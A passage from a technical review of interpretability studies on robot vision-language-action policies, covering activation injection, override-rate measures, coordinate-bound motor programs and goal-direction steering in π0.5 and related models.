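| Action tokens to instruction | 64 of 200 |

π0.5 therefore does use its ability to locate the named object, but the direct route often pulls the arm back to the training position. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route left 199 of 200 reaches intact. Both routes lead to the same place there, so ordinary tests hide the conflict.

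Zhang and colleagues turned these two blocks into a remedy that needs no training. At each denoising step, they compute the predicted update v and the two updates with one route blocked. The effect of a route is v minus the update without it. They amplify the effect of the image route, g, and remove the effect of the direct route, d:

new update = v + a·g − d

Suppose positive numbers move the arm towards the object's current position. If v is 2, and the update is 1 without the image route and 5 without the direct route, then g = 2 − 1 = 1 and d = 2 − 5 = −3. With a = 2, the new update is 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. For moved objects on LIBERO-PRO's Object suite, the method raised the share of rollouts that reached the target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%.

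*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) proposes a related remedy, Counterfactual Action Guidance, which strengthens the influence of the instruction as a whole. Zhang and colleagues object that this also strengthens the direct route, the one that leads π0.5 to the wrong place.

### Replaying another task's activations

Grant and colleagues studied the same failures by copying activations from one rollout into another. Their method, like the replacement of whole activations in MolmoAct2, builds on activation patching. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses activation patching to measure how much the output depends on a particular layer and position.

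Activation injection extends this to a whole rollout. The researchers record a successful rollout of task A, the source. While the robot attempts task B, the destination, they overwrite its activations at every time step t:

h_B(t) ← h_A(t)

In π0.5, this was done in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, at all 50 action tokens. Across 1,968 rollouts, the robot completed task B in only 2.6%, and its movements resembled task A more than task B in 99.6%.

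This second figure is the override rate. It depends on the difference between two cosine similarities:

Δ = cos(injected movement, source movement) − cos(injected movement, destination movement)

A positive Δ counts as an override. The main results exclude ties, where Δ lies between −0.05 and 0.05. For example, 10 comparisons might give four values above 0.05, one below −0.05 and five ties, only one of which is positive. The override rate would then be 4/5 (80%) without ties and 5/10 (50%) with them.

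| Policy | Override without ties | Override with ties | Movement measure for the rate with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | action commands |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | action commands |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | end-effector velocity |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | separate classifier without ties |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | end-effector velocity |

X-VLA's near-perfect rate depends heavily on excluding ties, which make up 60% of its steps when the researchers compare action commands. Including ties lowers its rate to 39.5% on that measure.

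Ties explain little of GR00T's gap between 57.0% and 6.7%. Only 5.6% of cases are ties on the velocity measure, so excluding them could raise 6.7% to at most 7.1%. The 57.0% comes from comparing action commands, which also include rotation and the gripper, while velocity describes how the arm moved through space. GR00T's commands may resemble the source even when its path does not. The rates also come from different numbers of rollouts, 270 for commands and 180 for velocity.

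π0.5's result holds up better. When Grant and colleagues compared the shapes of whole paths, 91% of injected rollouts on Goal and 86% on Spatial were closer to the source. On LIBERO-10 the share was 46%, from only 24 rollouts, many of which ended early.

Their earlier test with random activations of the same length served as a control. Its override rate over 200 rollouts was 45.5%, about what chance would give. The effect therefore depends on the content of the recorded activations, not just the size of the disturbance.

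### Are the movements tied to fixed coordinates?

Grant and colleagues interpret the replay as evidence of a "coordinate-bound motor program", a movement aimed at fixed positions in the workspace rather than at visible objects. They tested this on a UR10e robot arm controlled by π0.5, which was fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks, including putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a gray block on a blue one.

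| Injected activations | Block task during toy instruction | Toy task during block instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded from the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random, same length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight rollouts that did not count as the toy task, the arm still began by reaching for the toy and changed course only after failing to grasp it. The researchers then moved the source task's object 10–15 cm from its recorded position. With injection, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper on nothing, or on another block if one was there.

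However, the injection method makes this outcome almost inevitable. Layer 17 is the last layer of π0.5's expert, and only a normalisation and a linear map separate it from the predicted update. Overwriting its output fixes the updates at all ten denoising steps, whatever the cameras show. If the recorded run started from noise ω_A and produced the action a_A, a new run that starts from ω_B produces

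a = a_A + (ω_B − ω_A)

For example, if the recorded run went from 0.5 to 0.3, its updates subtracted 0.2 in total. With the same updates, a run that starts from −0.1 ends at −0.3, and a run that starts from 0.5 ends at 0.3. Grant and colleagues confirmed in simulation that reusing the noise reproduces the recorded action exactly, and they reused the same noise on the real arm.

Injection on the UR10e therefore plays back recorded motor commands. Even a policy that tracked objects perfectly would reach for the old position if researchers replaced its commands with recorded ones. In the trials without injection, which are more revealing, the UR10e policy reached for the displaced object.

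The simulated rollouts used fresh noise, which adds an error to each action. In two tests, this error was 2.18 and 3.73, compared with an action length of 1.03. Random errors probably partly cancel out when the override measure compares directions over a whole episode. The measure also depends little on the order of the time steps. In one test, 87% of rollouts still counted as overrides after the recorded time steps were shuffled, although shuffled commands could hardly carry out the source task.

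Grant and colleagues also discuss the objection that injected activations lie outside the policy's normal range. At layer 16, only 0.4% of them fell within the region that contains 95% of normal activations, when the researchers defined that region without the source tasks. They reply that random activations are at least as abnormal but do not produce the source movement. This rules out abnormality alone as the cause of the override, but playback also explains the difference between source and random activations.

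The other objection is that the movements might be tied to the scene rather than the workspace. Shifting the table and everything on it together would show which, but Grant and colleagues did not try this. The test would have to use the unmodified policy, because recorded commands would send the arm to the same place relative to its base whichever explanation is right.

Tests without injected activations give better evidence that policies memorise object positions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, five of six policies almost always closed the gripper where the moved object had been in training, and the sixth, π0.5, usually did. On LIBERO-PRO, moving objects reduced π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. Swann and colleagues also found many scene-specific features, which is consistent with memorisation. But π0.5 sometimes reached the moved object in simulation and did so on the UR10e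 arm. The tendency to reach for training positions is therefore strong but not a fixed property of the model, and it probably depends on the training data.

A transplant is more informative if the expert still has to compute the movement. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) replaces only the information that selected expert layers read from the backbone. It uses the same noise in both runs and compares the result with the path the policy takes when it is actually given the instruction for the other object.

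### Restoring a goal without an instruction

Grant and colleagues also took activations recorded in rollouts with the correct instruction and transplanted them into π0.5's backbone. When the prompt was empty, this raised success from 6% to 80% on Goal and from 22% to 70% on Object. They cite the recovery as evidence that visual context dominates, but the backbone processes both images and text, so the transplant may have restored the instruction.

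A later experiment in the same study isolates the instruction. The researchers replaced it with a filler string of function words with the same number of tokens, and recorded the backbone's activations with each text. Subtracting the filler activations from the real ones and averaging over the instruction's positions gives a single direction g, scaled to length 1. During a rollout with the filler, they added this direction at every instruction position:

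h′ = h + ρ‖h‖g

The setting ρ controls the strength. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so with g = (0, 1) and ρ = 0.4 the result is (3, 6).

They also tried adding a separate difference at each position, and replacing the instruction activations with their averages under the real instruction. The table gives the number of rollouts that completed the chosen task.

| Edit | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
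|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real instruction, no edit | 139/150 | 46/50 | 86/90 | 91/100 | 30/30 |
| Filler, no edit | 12/150 | 0/50 | 2/90 | 3/100 | 6/30 |
| Activations replaced | 137/150 | 44/50 | – | – | – |
| Difference at each position | – | 26/50 | 50/90 | 93/100 | 8/30 |
| Single direction | 113/150 | 0/150 | – | – | – |
| Random edit of the same size | 6/150 | 0/150 | 3/90 | 10/100 | 6/30 |
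| Edit from another task | 2/150 | 1/150 | 0/90 | 0/100 | 0/30 |

One direction in layer 2 of π0.5's backbone restored the chosen task in 113 of 150 rollouts and worked for nine of the ten Goal tasks. A random edit worked in only 6 of 150, and edits from other tasks also failed, so the effect depends on which goal the direction represents. SmolVLA needed different edits at different positions, and OpenVLA-OFT barely responded to any edit.

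An initial search at layers 9 and 13 of π0.5 found no effect, which makes sense if the expert gets much of the goal from early backbone layers.

These results are hard to reconcile with a policy that merely stores its instruction, because the encoded goal determines what the robot does in a scene with several possible tasks. The results do not contradict the failures with changed targets, since the filler text contains no competing goal and the edit specifies a task that the policy already performs in that scene. The objects were also in familiar arrangements, so the direction, like the BOWL feature, could represent a place instead of an object. Adding the direction while the instruction specifies another task, and after moving the object, would address both limits.
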